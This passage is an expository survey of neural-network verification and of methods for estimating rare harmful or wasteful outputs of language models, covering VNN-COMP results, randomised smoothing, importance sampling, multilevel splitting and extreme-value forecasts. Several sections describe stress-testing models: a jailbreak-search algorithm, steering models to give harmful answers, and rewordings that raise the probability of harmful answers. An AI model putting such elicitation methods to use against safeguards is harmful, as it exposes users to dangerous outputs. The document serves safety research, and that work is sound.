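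Verifiers avoid checking most of the patterns by computing bounds. Suppose a verifier must prove that the output of the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x), which never exceeds 0, stays below 0.1 for x between −1 and 1. It can bound each neuron by a straight line. ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(2x) is at least x/2, so the output is at most 1/2. This bound is too loose, so the verifier splits the range at x = 0. The output is −x for x ≥ 0, where both neurons are on, and 0 for x ≤ 0, where both are off, so it stays below 0.1 in both halves. This method is called branch and bound. In the worst case every split doubles the number of cases, but with good bounds many cases need no further splitting.

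*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them, proving safety in 1,982 and finding violations in 1,182. Three tools solved all 186 problems about an aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose networks have 300 neurons each, within about two minutes per problem. Some of these problems originally took days. α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 properties of the largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change.

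The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. On two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, α,β-CROWN solved only 123 of 200 problems, even though each colour value could change by at most 1/255. The benchmark excluded problems that a simple method could solve.

How a network is trained strongly affects how well it can be verified. The table shows image classifiers trained to be verifiable. Certified accuracy is the share of 10,000 test images that the network labels correctly and for which the label provably stays the same under every permitted change.

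| Images | Permitted change per colour value | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Certified accuracy combines a worst-case guarantee around each certified image with an average over test images. The average, 66% here, applies to new images only if they come from the same distribution as the test images. An operator can avoid this dependence by running the verifier on each new image, if the application allows enough time.

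Exact verification is far from covering a chatbot, as the competition's text problems show. In these problems, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The verifier checks the smallest box that contains the lists for a sentence and its computer-generated variants. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 boxes and found violations in 662 of them. A violating point need not correspond to any real sentence, and the proofs do not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

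A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produces it. The competition's organisers can check a claimed violation by running the network, but they can refute a claim of safety only if another tool finds a valid violation. The tool ACT declared all 200 vision-transformer problems safe, and no competitor contradicted it, but the organisers recorded ten incorrect results from ACT on other problems. α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs of safety as a longer-term goal for the competition.

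### Noise in the weights

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves that some hard verification problems stay hard when a little random noise is added to the network's weights, so their difficulty does not depend on finely tuned weights. By contrast, hard instances of linear programming, such as the Klee–Minty cubes, tend to become easy when noise is added to every coefficient.

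In his model, an adversary chooses a network with weights between −1 and 1. Independent Gaussian noise of level τ then changes every weight and bias, and the results are rounded to a fixed number of binary digits and clipped to the range −2 to 2. The verifier sees the noisy weights and must always be right about the noisy network, so only its running time is averaged over the noise.

The adversary hides a logic formula in the network. The formula consists of m clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The value of "A" is its input x, and the value of "not A" is 1 − x. Each clause becomes four neurons:

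- Three neurons, one for each term of the clause, compute ReLU(value − 1/2). The network adds 2/3 of each to its output.
- One neuron computes ReLU(average of the three values − 1/3). The network subtracts it from its output.

If k of the three terms are true, the first three neurons together add k/3. The fourth subtracts (k − 1)/3 when k is at least 1, and nothing when k is 0. A satisfied clause therefore contributes 1/3 and an unsatisfied one contributes 0. Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the network's output. When every input is 1/2, for example, each clause contributes −1/6. The network's maximum over the whole box is therefore one third of the largest number of clauses that can hold at once.

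Noise could easily hide a difference of one clause. But Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard even to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once from formulas in which at most 90% can. With 6,000 clauses, the maximum output is 2,000 in the first case and at most 1,800 in the second. A threshold of 1,900 leaves a margin of 100 on both sides, or m/60 for m clauses.

Soltanalian then adds up how much each noisy weight can move the output. At τ = 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005), the total for 6,000 clauses is at most about 54 on average, whatever the input. The margin and this average both grow in proportion to the number of clauses, m, while random fluctuations around the average grow only like √m. The noise therefore changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8), or 0.03% for the proof's smallest formulas, which have 64 clauses.

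His simulations illustrate why the margin must grow. He joined up to 128 small networks and measured the noise level at which his bound on the output's movement still guaranteed the answer half the time. This level stayed near 0.0011 when every network contributed to the margin, but fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085 when only one did.

Suppose some exact verifier had smoothed polynomial running time, as one version of the simplex method does. One could turn any such formula into a network, add the noise, and run the verifier, stopping it if it took more than 100 times its expected time. This procedure would give the right answer about 98% of the time, so every problem in NP would belong to BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error. Most researchers believe that NP is not contained in BPP.

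The result comes from a single-author technical report, and Soltanalian discloses that he made substantial use of language models to explore the proof and draft the text, but the argument is short and its central calculations are elementary. A more important limitation is that the theorem concerns networks an adversary designs. It doesn't predict how long verification takes for networks trained on real data, and it doesn't rule out fast algorithms for special cases such as a fixed number of inputs. The noise is also very small compared with the weights, so the theorem leaves open whether much larger noise would help.

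Small encodings of this type are not difficult in practice. The competition includes 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables, encoded as ReLU networks in a similar way, and four tools solved all of them. This does not contradict the hardness results, which describe how the running time must eventually grow for the worst formulas. Soltanalian's theorem and the result of Daniely and colleagues on learning smoothed networks show only that noise in the weights does not, in general, remove worst-case hardness.

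### Weights that are not known exactly

Soltanalian's verifier has access to the noisy weights. But when a chip stores weights as electrical charges, they may differ slightly from the intended ones, and their exact values may be unknown. Verifying safety then means checking that the network behaves properly for every input and every combination of weights within the tolerances.

Wurm proves that this is a harder kind of problem, even for networks without ReLU, in which each neuron outputs its weighted sum. Such a network is a linear function when its weights are known, and verifying it takes polynomial time. When the weights are uncertain, a signal that passes through two connections is multiplied by two unknowns. Requiring certain outputs to equal 1 or each other then expresses constraints such as a·b = 1 and a + b = c, where a, b and c are unknown weights. Enough of these constraints can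 encode any system of polynomial equations.

Deciding whether uncertain weights can produce a specified bad output is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems equivalent to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This class contains NP and is probably larger. Tighter manufacturing tolerances do not remove this hardness, since the proof still works when the tolerances shrink like any fixed power of 1/(number of weights).

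The proof relies on some weights being used in two places, as in convolutional networks, which apply the same weights across an image. Wurm leaves open both the case where every connection has its own independent weight and the case where only one weight is uncertain. The main consequence for tool builders is that they cannot simply add the weights as unknowns to an existing verifier's linear constraints. They need methods for polynomial constraints, or bounds that may be inconclusive.

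### Bounding the probability of a violation

When a violation exists, an operator may still want to know how likely it is. Probabilistic verification bounds the probability that a network satisfies a safety condition under a specified input distribution. Computing this probability exactly is at least as hard as exact verification. If some input pushes the output above the threshold, so do all inputs sufficiently close to it, and these have positive probability under a distribution with positive density everywhere in the box. The condition therefore holds with probability 1 only if no violation exists.

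A bound can be much easier to obtain. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that computes a guaranteed range for the probability of safety by looking for regions that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe.

1. Sample inputs and run the network on them to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs.
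2. Fit a regression tree to the samples. The tree cuts the input space into boxes, with cuts placed near the safety boundary.
3. Look for boxes in which every input is safe, or every input is unsafe.
4. Add up the probabilities. The safe boxes give a lower bound on the probability of safety, and 1 minus the total for the unsafe boxes gives an upper bound.
5. Subdivide the undecided regions, giving priority to those with more probability, and repeat until the range is narrow enough.

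For example, suppose a network computes ReLU(x + y − 1.5) from two uniformly random inputs x and y between 0 and 1, and is unsafe when the output is positive. The true probability of safety is 87.5%. If the input square is divided into 16 equal boxes, 13 are entirely safe, one is entirely unsafe, and two contain both kinds of input, so the guaranteed range is 81.25% to 93.75%. Repeatedly quartering only the mixed boxes narrows the range to a width of 0.4 percentage points after about 250 boxes, compared with more than 16,000 in a uniform grid of the same fineness.

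The saving shrinks as the number of inputs grows, because the boundary becomes larger. With d inputs, a range of width w takes on the order of (1/w)^(d−1) boxes when the boundary runs at an angle to the axes. For a width of one percentage point, this is 100 boxes with two inputs, 10⁸ with five and 10¹⁸ with ten. Well-placed cuts can reduce these numbers but do not in general remove the exponential growth. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits on the weighted sums inside the neurons instead of on the inputs, so its cuts can follow the boundaries where neurons switch on or off.

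Simple sampling doesn't become less accurate as the number of input variables grows. With 10,000 random samples, the estimate in the example has a standard error of 0.33 percentage points. Guaranteed ranges are more useful when the permitted failure probability is tiny. Suppose a controller has five independent Gaussian inputs, and an exact verifier proves that it is safe whenever all five are within 6.4 standard deviations of their means. The probability of a violation is then below one in a billion. Establishing the same bound by sampling, at 95% confidence, would take about three billion tests without a failure.

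This strength depends on the tail of the distribution, which is the hardest part to know. If a system fails when one Gaussian disturbance exceeds 4.75 standard deviations, its failure probability is one in a million. If the true standard deviation is 20% larger than specified, the probability is 37 times as high. The density-ratio inequality cannot correct the bound, because the ratio of the true density to the specified one grows without limit far from the centre, which makes σ zero.

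Ignoring correlations can do even more damage. Suppose a system adds up 100 measurement errors, each with standard deviation 1, and fails when the sum exceeds 47.5. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, the sum has a standard deviation of 10, and the failure probability is again one in a million. If every pair has a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of the sum is 33 and the failure probability is 7.5%. A verifier that assumed independence would then understate the failure probability by a factor of 75,000, even if its arithmetic were correct.

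Some methods replace part of a proof with samples, without needing to know the true input distribution. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) estimates the range of values inside the network from sampled inputs and uses these narrower ranges in an ordinary verifier's linear bounds. The result holds with a stated confidence, and the method can give information about competition problems that exact tools cannot decide. But the sampled ranges may miss a small fraction of inputs, and on those the bounds could be wrong by any amount. This is acceptable for random disturbances that resemble the samples, but an attacker can search for the inputs they missed.

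The competition provides a small test of verdicts based on sampling. One tool, SobolBox, samples inputs and searches near those that give the most extreme outputs. It declares a network safe when it finds no violation and the observed range of outputs excludes one. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but not sound. On 21 problems about image generators, the two leading tools each found 12 violations. SobolBox found 10 and received two penalties for incorrect results, which suggests that it declared the other two networks safe. These networks have only five inputs, so even in low dimension the set of violating inputs can be small enough for a deliberate search to miss.

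### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the heavy computation of exact verification. It also avoids the need to guess a noise distribution, because the system adds the noise itself. It works with any classifier, called the base classifier. For an input x, the smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier gives most often to noisy copies x + τz, where z is standard Gaussian noise. The aim is to prove that no small change to x alters this label.

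Suppose the base classifier answers "cat" on noisy copies of a photograph with probability p > 1/2, and an attacker then shifts the photograph by a vector of length r. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the following argument in 2019 to show how far the probability of "cat" can fall.

1. Compare how likely a noisy copy is to land at a given point before and after the shift. The ratio of the two densities depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of the shift, and it grows exponentially with that distance.
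2. The probability of "cat" falls most if the base classifier answers "cat" exactly where this ratio is lowest. These points fill a halfspace, on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Any other region with probability p before the shift keeps at least as much probability after it.
3. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse function. For the halfspace to have probability p, its boundary must be at distance τΦ⁻¹(p) from x.
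4. The shift moves the centre of the noise closer to the boundary by r. The probability of "cat" is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/τ), which is above 1/2 as long as r is less than τΦ⁻¹(p).

The label therefore cannot change within the certified radius

τΦ⁻¹(p)

For τ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. If each colour value lies between 0 and 1, changing a single value moves the input by at most 1, so the radius covers every such attack. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values and moves the input by √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the radius.

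The proof treats the base classifier as a black box, so it works for networks far too large for exact verification. The operator estimates p by running the base classifier on many noisy copies of the input. If 688 copies all receive the label "cat", the bound for tests without a failure implies that p is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. If 100,000 copies all receive that label, the lower bound on p gives a radius of about 3.8τ. Doubling that radius at the same τ would take about 5 × 10¹⁴ copies, so in practice a larger radius requires more noise.

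The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier. Near the edge of the certified radius, the probability of "cat" may be barely above 1/2, so the operator needs many noisy copies to identify it as the most likely class. In the example, an attack of length 1.15 can reduce this probability to 51%, and the operator would need tens of thousands of copies to distinguish that reliably from a tie. An attack of half the certified radius leaves "cat" with at least 88%, so a hundred copies are enough.

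The argument requires no assumption about the input distribution. The earlier example with 100 measurement errors failed because the errors were correlated in a way nobody had specified. Here the operator generates the noise, and so can set its level and make it independent. The attacker may know τ and the whole base classifier, and may choose any input within the radius, provided the system draws fresh noise afterwards. The guarantee holds in the worst case around each certified input, with a small probability of error that comes only from the operator's sampling.

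More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it lowers accuracy because the base classifier has to label noisier inputs. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, at radius 0.5, but only 12% at radius 3. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 71% by using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise before classification.

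The certified radius measures the Euclidean length of a change, which is a severe limitation when an attacker can change every colour value slightly. A change of size ε in each of d values has length ε√d. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a radius of 1.16 allows every value to change by about 5/255. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the same radius allows only about 0.8/255, less than one step on the usual colour scale.

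To protect such a photograph against changes of 8/255 in every value, the radius would have to be 12.2. With 100,000 unanimous noisy copies, this requires τ = 3.2, so the standard deviation of the noise would be more than three times the range from black to white. Other kinds of noise cannot solve the problem, because Avrim Blum and colleagues proved in 2020 that any noise that certifies changes of size ε in every value, for all base classifiers, must have a standard deviation of order at least ε√d in almost every value. This limit does not apply to methods that use the network's internal structure, as exact verifiers do.

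Both approaches also certify a network only against changes that someone has specified. *Science of Safe AI* notes that in practice, disturbances to computer vision come from rain, fog or man-made alterations to the scene, which do not resemble small independent changes in pixel values. One set of problems in the competition involves a moving camera, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

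Text needs a different kind of noise, such as hiding all but a few randomly chosen words from the base classifier. Suppose the system keeps 10 words of a 100-word message in their original positions, and the base classifier outputs "spam" with probability 99%. If a spammer replaces six words, there is a 52% probability that none of the replacements are among the 10 visible words. In that case the visible text is the same as it would have been before the attack, so the probability of "spam" can fall by at most 48 percentage points, to 51%. The label therefore stays "spam" after any six replacements, but might not after seven. The proof assumes nothing about the distribution of messages, but the base classifier has to recognise spam from a tenth of the words.

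## Estimating rare failures of language models

Exact verifiers cannot yet handle large language models, and randomly hiding words protects a classifier against only a few word replacements. A less ambitious aim is to estimate how often a model fails. This requires a distribution of prompts and a detector that marks each output as acceptable or bad. The failure probability is the chance that a prompt drawn from this distribution leads to a bad output.

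Plain sampling is impractical for measuring very small failure probabilities. A service that answers a billion prompts a day would fail about once a day if its failure rate were one in a billion. Under the zero-failure bound, showing that the rate is no higher than this takes three billion tests with no failures. Low-probability estimation is the problem of estimating such rates with far fewer runs of the model.

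### Random prompts and random outputs

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the probability that a given prompt produces a bad output the prompt's elicitation probability.

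The failure probability is the average elicitation probability over all prompts, so two chatbots that fail in very different ways can both have a failure probability of one in a million. For the first chatbot, one prompt in a million could always produce a bad output while the rest never do. An attacker who finds such a prompt can make the chatbot fail every time. For the second, every prompt could have an elicitation probability of one in a million. The choice of prompt then makes no difference, but anyone who repeats a question a million times will probably get at least one bad answer.

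Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most likely token. The prompt then determines the output, so every elicitation probability is 0 or 1, and only the choice of prompt is random.

### Importance sampling

Wu and Hilton (2024), of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studied the greedy case in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The rare event was that a particular target token received the highest score as the next token after a random prompt.

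Two of their four methods use importance sampling, which draws prompts from a different distribution where failures are common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model fails only when three particular words appear at three particular positions, and each word has a probability of 1 in 1,000 at its position. The failure probability is 10⁻⁹. If the new distribution raises each word's probability to 1/2, one prompt in eight causes a failure. Each failing prompt is (1/500)³, or 8 × 10⁻⁹, times as likely under the original distribution as under the new one, so each failure counts as 8 × 10⁻⁹ instead of 1. The average over all samples is then 10⁻⁹, with a standard error of about 8% for a thousand samples.

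In practice nobody knows in advance which words matter. Wu and Hilton's simpler method uses the network's gradient to estimate how much each possible token would raise the target's score, then makes the tokens that would raise it more likely, treating each position separately. It misses effects that depend on combinations of tokens, such as a score that is high only when the last two tokens are the same. Their other method can find these by moving from prompt to prompt, changing one token at a time and spending more time on prompts with a high target score. Wu and Hilton adapted its steps from an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

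Importance sampling works only if the search finds prompts that cause the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding a prompt with a particular 256-bit hash is infeasible, so the search would fail and the estimate would be zero. But it is easy to estimate that the probability is about 2⁻²⁵⁶, because the hashes behave like random strings.

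### Extrapolation from activations

The two remaining methods don't require the event to occur in the sample. They run the model on random prompts, record its activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to its output) or its token scores, and extrapolate to values not in the sample.

The better of these methods, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each prompt's activations into a part along a direction that favours the target token and a remainder. QLD then combines every first part with every remainder, so 65,536 real prompts yield 4.3 billion artificial combinations. Its estimate is the share of combinations in which the target token has the highest logit. Sorting makes it unnecessary to check each combination individually.

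QLD assumes that the two parts are independent, but its construction only makes them uncorrelated. For instance, a random number between −1 and 1 is uncorrelated with its own square, even though it determines the square.

The simplest method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Wu and Hilton compared the methods on models with one, two and four layers. They used eight prompt distributions, including random English words, random Python tokens and random hexadecimal characters, and drew each token independently. For each model and distribution, they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They estimated the reference probabilities from about 4.3 billion random prompts and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

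Both importance sampling methods did better than QLD, and QLD did better than the bell-curve method, which barely improved on a constant guess. The gradient method worked best on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

Importance sampling did better in the comparison, but Wu and Hilton are still interested in using activation methods in training. Lowering an importance sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, in which developers find prompts that cause failures and train the model on them. Training the model to lower an activation-based estimate could in principle reduce failures that no search can find.

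### Scoring the estimators

To compare estimates across many orders of magnitude, Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid infinite losses, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the reference probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a user would not have those probabilities, because they are what the user wants to estimate.

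Their alternative integrates |t − p|/(t + ε)^α over t between the estimate and the true probability p. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how heavily the loss penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. When ε is negligible, α = 1.5 penalises overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally, and α = 2 gives Wu and Hilton's loss. The loss is proper for every α, so an estimator minimises its expected loss by reporting its actual estimate.

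Parulekar and Liu also propose a new estimator based on multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event in stages:

1. Draw many lists of activations from a distribution fitted to those that random prompts produce.
2. Score each list by the target token's margin over its strongest competitor. The event occurs when the margin is at least zero.
3. Set a threshold that only some of the lists pass, say a tenth. Discard the others and replace them with copies of the survivors.
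4. Move the copies by small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the threshold.
5. Repeat with higher thresholds until the margin reaches zero, and multiply the shares that passed.

If a tenth of the samples pass each stage, an event that takes nine stages to reach has a probability of 10⁻⁹. Plain sampling would need billions of draws to produce such an event even a few times.

On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the ranking of methods depended on α, which sets how heavily underestimates are penalized. At α = 1.5, multilevel splitting beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD did better than multilevel splitting because it tends to overestimate, which is penalized less. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

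An estimator that errs on the high side may well be preferable for a safety audit, but QLD's estimates are not upper bounds and are not guaranteed to be too high on another model. The errors of the activation methods also vary a lot between target tokens, with a typical spread between a factor of 4 and a factor of 1,000. Sampling error in the reference values contributes little to this spread. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion prompts produce the event about four times, for a standard error of only 48%.

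Activation methods can also count failures that could never happen, because the sampler may reach activations that no real text can produce. Parulekar and Liu therefore call their estimates diagnostic evidence, not a certificate. Both studies cover only single tokens, greedy decoding, random strings and networks with at most four layers.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

Jones and colleagues start from prompts on which the model has not yet failed. Each prompt has an elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model fails when given that prompt. A single test is unlikely to distinguish a probability of 10⁻⁴ from one of 10⁻¹², but the difference helps predict failures in larger samples. If the highest elicitation probability keeps rising as the sample grows, a larger sample will eventually contain a prompt on which the model fails often.

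Extreme value theory describes how the largest value in a sample grows with the sample's size. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel shape, for the transformed elicitation probability −ln(−ln p). The logarithm of the highest elicitation probability then shrinks towards zero as a power of the number of prompts. For example, suppose the highest probability is about 10⁻⁸ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent halved when the number of prompts grew tenfold, so the forecast halves it again with each further tenfold increase, giving 10⁻² for 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit the relationship to the ten highest values in the evaluation set.

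In their main experiment, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They then calculated the probability that each of four Claude models would give one specific harmful answer. This calculation requires only the models' token probabilities, not sampled outputs.

The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the transformed values. About 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. When 900 prompts were used to predict the highest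 probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

The same forecasts give the probability of at least one bad output across a whole deployment. This probability can be high even when each prompt is very unlikely to produce a bad output. If each of 100,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one bad output is 63%. Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts for up to 500,000 prompts. Forecasts made from 1,000 evaluation prompts had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

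One specific sentence represents the range of harmful answers poorly, so they also sampled outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a revealing keyword. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any prompt in the larger set would have an elicitation probability above 50%.

Jones and colleagues expect that the method could extend to billions of prompts, a much longer extrapolation than any they tested. In their experiment on choosing between two prompt generators, the forecasts' tendency to overestimate grew with the length of the extrapolation. Jones and colleagues also assume that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution.

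### Rare outputs for a fixed prompt

Measuring an elicitation probability is itself a rare-event problem when many different answers count as harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) holds the prompt fixed and estimates how often random decoding produces a harmful answer. The study tested five models with 313 harmful requests that contained no jailbreak. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

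| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is sensitive to mistakes by the detector, which was another language model. If a detector wrongly flags one in every 10,000 harmless answers, 63% of requests will have at least one flagged answer when each is sampled 10,000 times, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. No method can measure a failure rate far below its detector's false-alarm rate. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that language-model detectors make mistakes.

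The method uses importance sampling on the outputs to avoid generating 10,000 answers per request. It draws answers from an unsafe version of the model, made by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations so that harmful answers become more common. The vector is the difference between the average activations on unsafe and safe examples. Each answer is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

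An answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so weights can vary enormously for long answers, and a few answers may then dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce the variation by mixing the two models' token probabilities and by switching back to the original model after the first few tokens, which makes all later ratios 1.

They report that the method can estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, and that it generally matches plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The reference values came from 10,000 plain samples per request. At a probability of 10⁻³, those samples contain about ten harmful answers, which is enough for a rough check. At 10⁻⁴ they contain one on average and none 37% of the time, and the comparison excludes requests with none. The evidence is weak at 10⁻⁴ and absent below it, although the method returned estimates as low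 as 5 × 10⁻¹².

Small changes in a request's wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make the new versions better at eliciting harmful answers. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. Even an accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to similar prompts.

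They also used the estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst elicitation probability among the other 70%, with good results. However, they split the rewordings at random, so most of those in the larger group were probably very similar to some in the smaller one. New requests from real users could be much less similar to the requests used for the estimates.

### RARETRAP

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) returns to random prompts. Its method, RARETRAP, needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret. It looks for answers that waste computing resources because they are at least 20,000 tokens long or almost completely repetitive.

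RARETRAP applies multilevel splitting to prompts. Text can't be varied continuously, so RARETRAP draws 200 Gaussian numbers and uses a fixed formula to turn them into 40 points in the token embedding space of a second model, the surrogate. The token nearest each point goes into the prompt, so small changes to the 200 numbers give similar prompts. The splitting thresholds apply to the length or repetitiveness of the answer.

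Each completed stage keeps the most extreme tenth of the answers. For repetition in Qwen3-14B, the method completed three stages, and 41% of the final group reached the target. The estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.41, or 4.1 × 10⁻⁴, from 3,700 runs. Plain sampling with the same number of runs would produce one or two such answers.

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models. For six of them, the table shows the estimated probability of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, with two choices of surrogate.

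| Model | Surrogate: the model itself | Surrogate: Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.39% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

The surrogate only determines which prompts are likely, yet it changes the estimate for Nemotron by a factor of almost 60. The 40 tokens need not form a sentence, so neither column describes ordinary use. Eshra and colleagues present the figures as controlled reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often these failures occur in deployment.

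They also tested two commercial models with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate. The estimated probability of an answer reaching 20,000 tokens was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both at high reasoning settings. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts for Sonnet, another sign of how unusual the prompts are. These models did not use greedy decoding, so both probability estimates reflect randomness in the outputs as well as in the prompts.

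In 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models, the failure occurred in at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts, so plain sampling was enough to estimate how often it happens. Eshra and colleagues checked RARETRAP against plain sampling in four configurations, with five runs each. In every configuration, the average of the runs fell within the 95% confidence interval. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these checks cover, and say they have not validated much smaller estimates.

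The methods have therefore been through very different checks:

| Method | What is random | Access needed | Range of the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over prompts, QLD and splitting on activations | prompt | weights | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, one token, up to four layers |
| Extreme-value forecast | prompts, and outputs through their probabilities | token probabilities or many sampled answers | worst of up to 90,000 prompts |
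| Importance sampling from an unsafe version | output for a fixed prompt | weights | down to about 10⁻⁴ |
| RARETRAP | prompt, and output for the commercial models | answers only | four comparisons with plain sampling |

Only the first row reaches one in a billion, and it covers the least realistic models and events.

### Estimates from the network's structure

ARC wants to replace searching and sampling with calculation from the network's weights. ARC (2025) starts from a simple training scheme in which an optimiser looks for a prompt distribution that maximises the model's failure probability, while training changes the model to minimise it. If the optimiser could choose any distribution, it would put all the probability on the worst prompt, and the scheme would target a worst-case guarantee. Each training step requires an estimate of the failure probability, and sampling is far too slow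 when failures are rare.

Knowing a network's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare failure. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the failure probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the conditions separately takes about three million samples, whereas observing a single catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

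The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that such calculations can always do at least as well as sampling. For every network architecture, there should be an estimator that works on any network of this type once it receives a suitable explanation of the network's structure. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights, and no human needs to understand it. For any chosen ε, the estimator must meet three conditions:

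- Its running time is at most a constant multiple of 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its mean squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what 1/ε² random samples achieve.
- It is "mechanistic", meaning that it derives the estimate from the structure of the network.

An explanation could yield a correct estimate just by containing the answer. ARC prevents this by having the estimator answer randomly chosen questions about the network and averaging its error over them.

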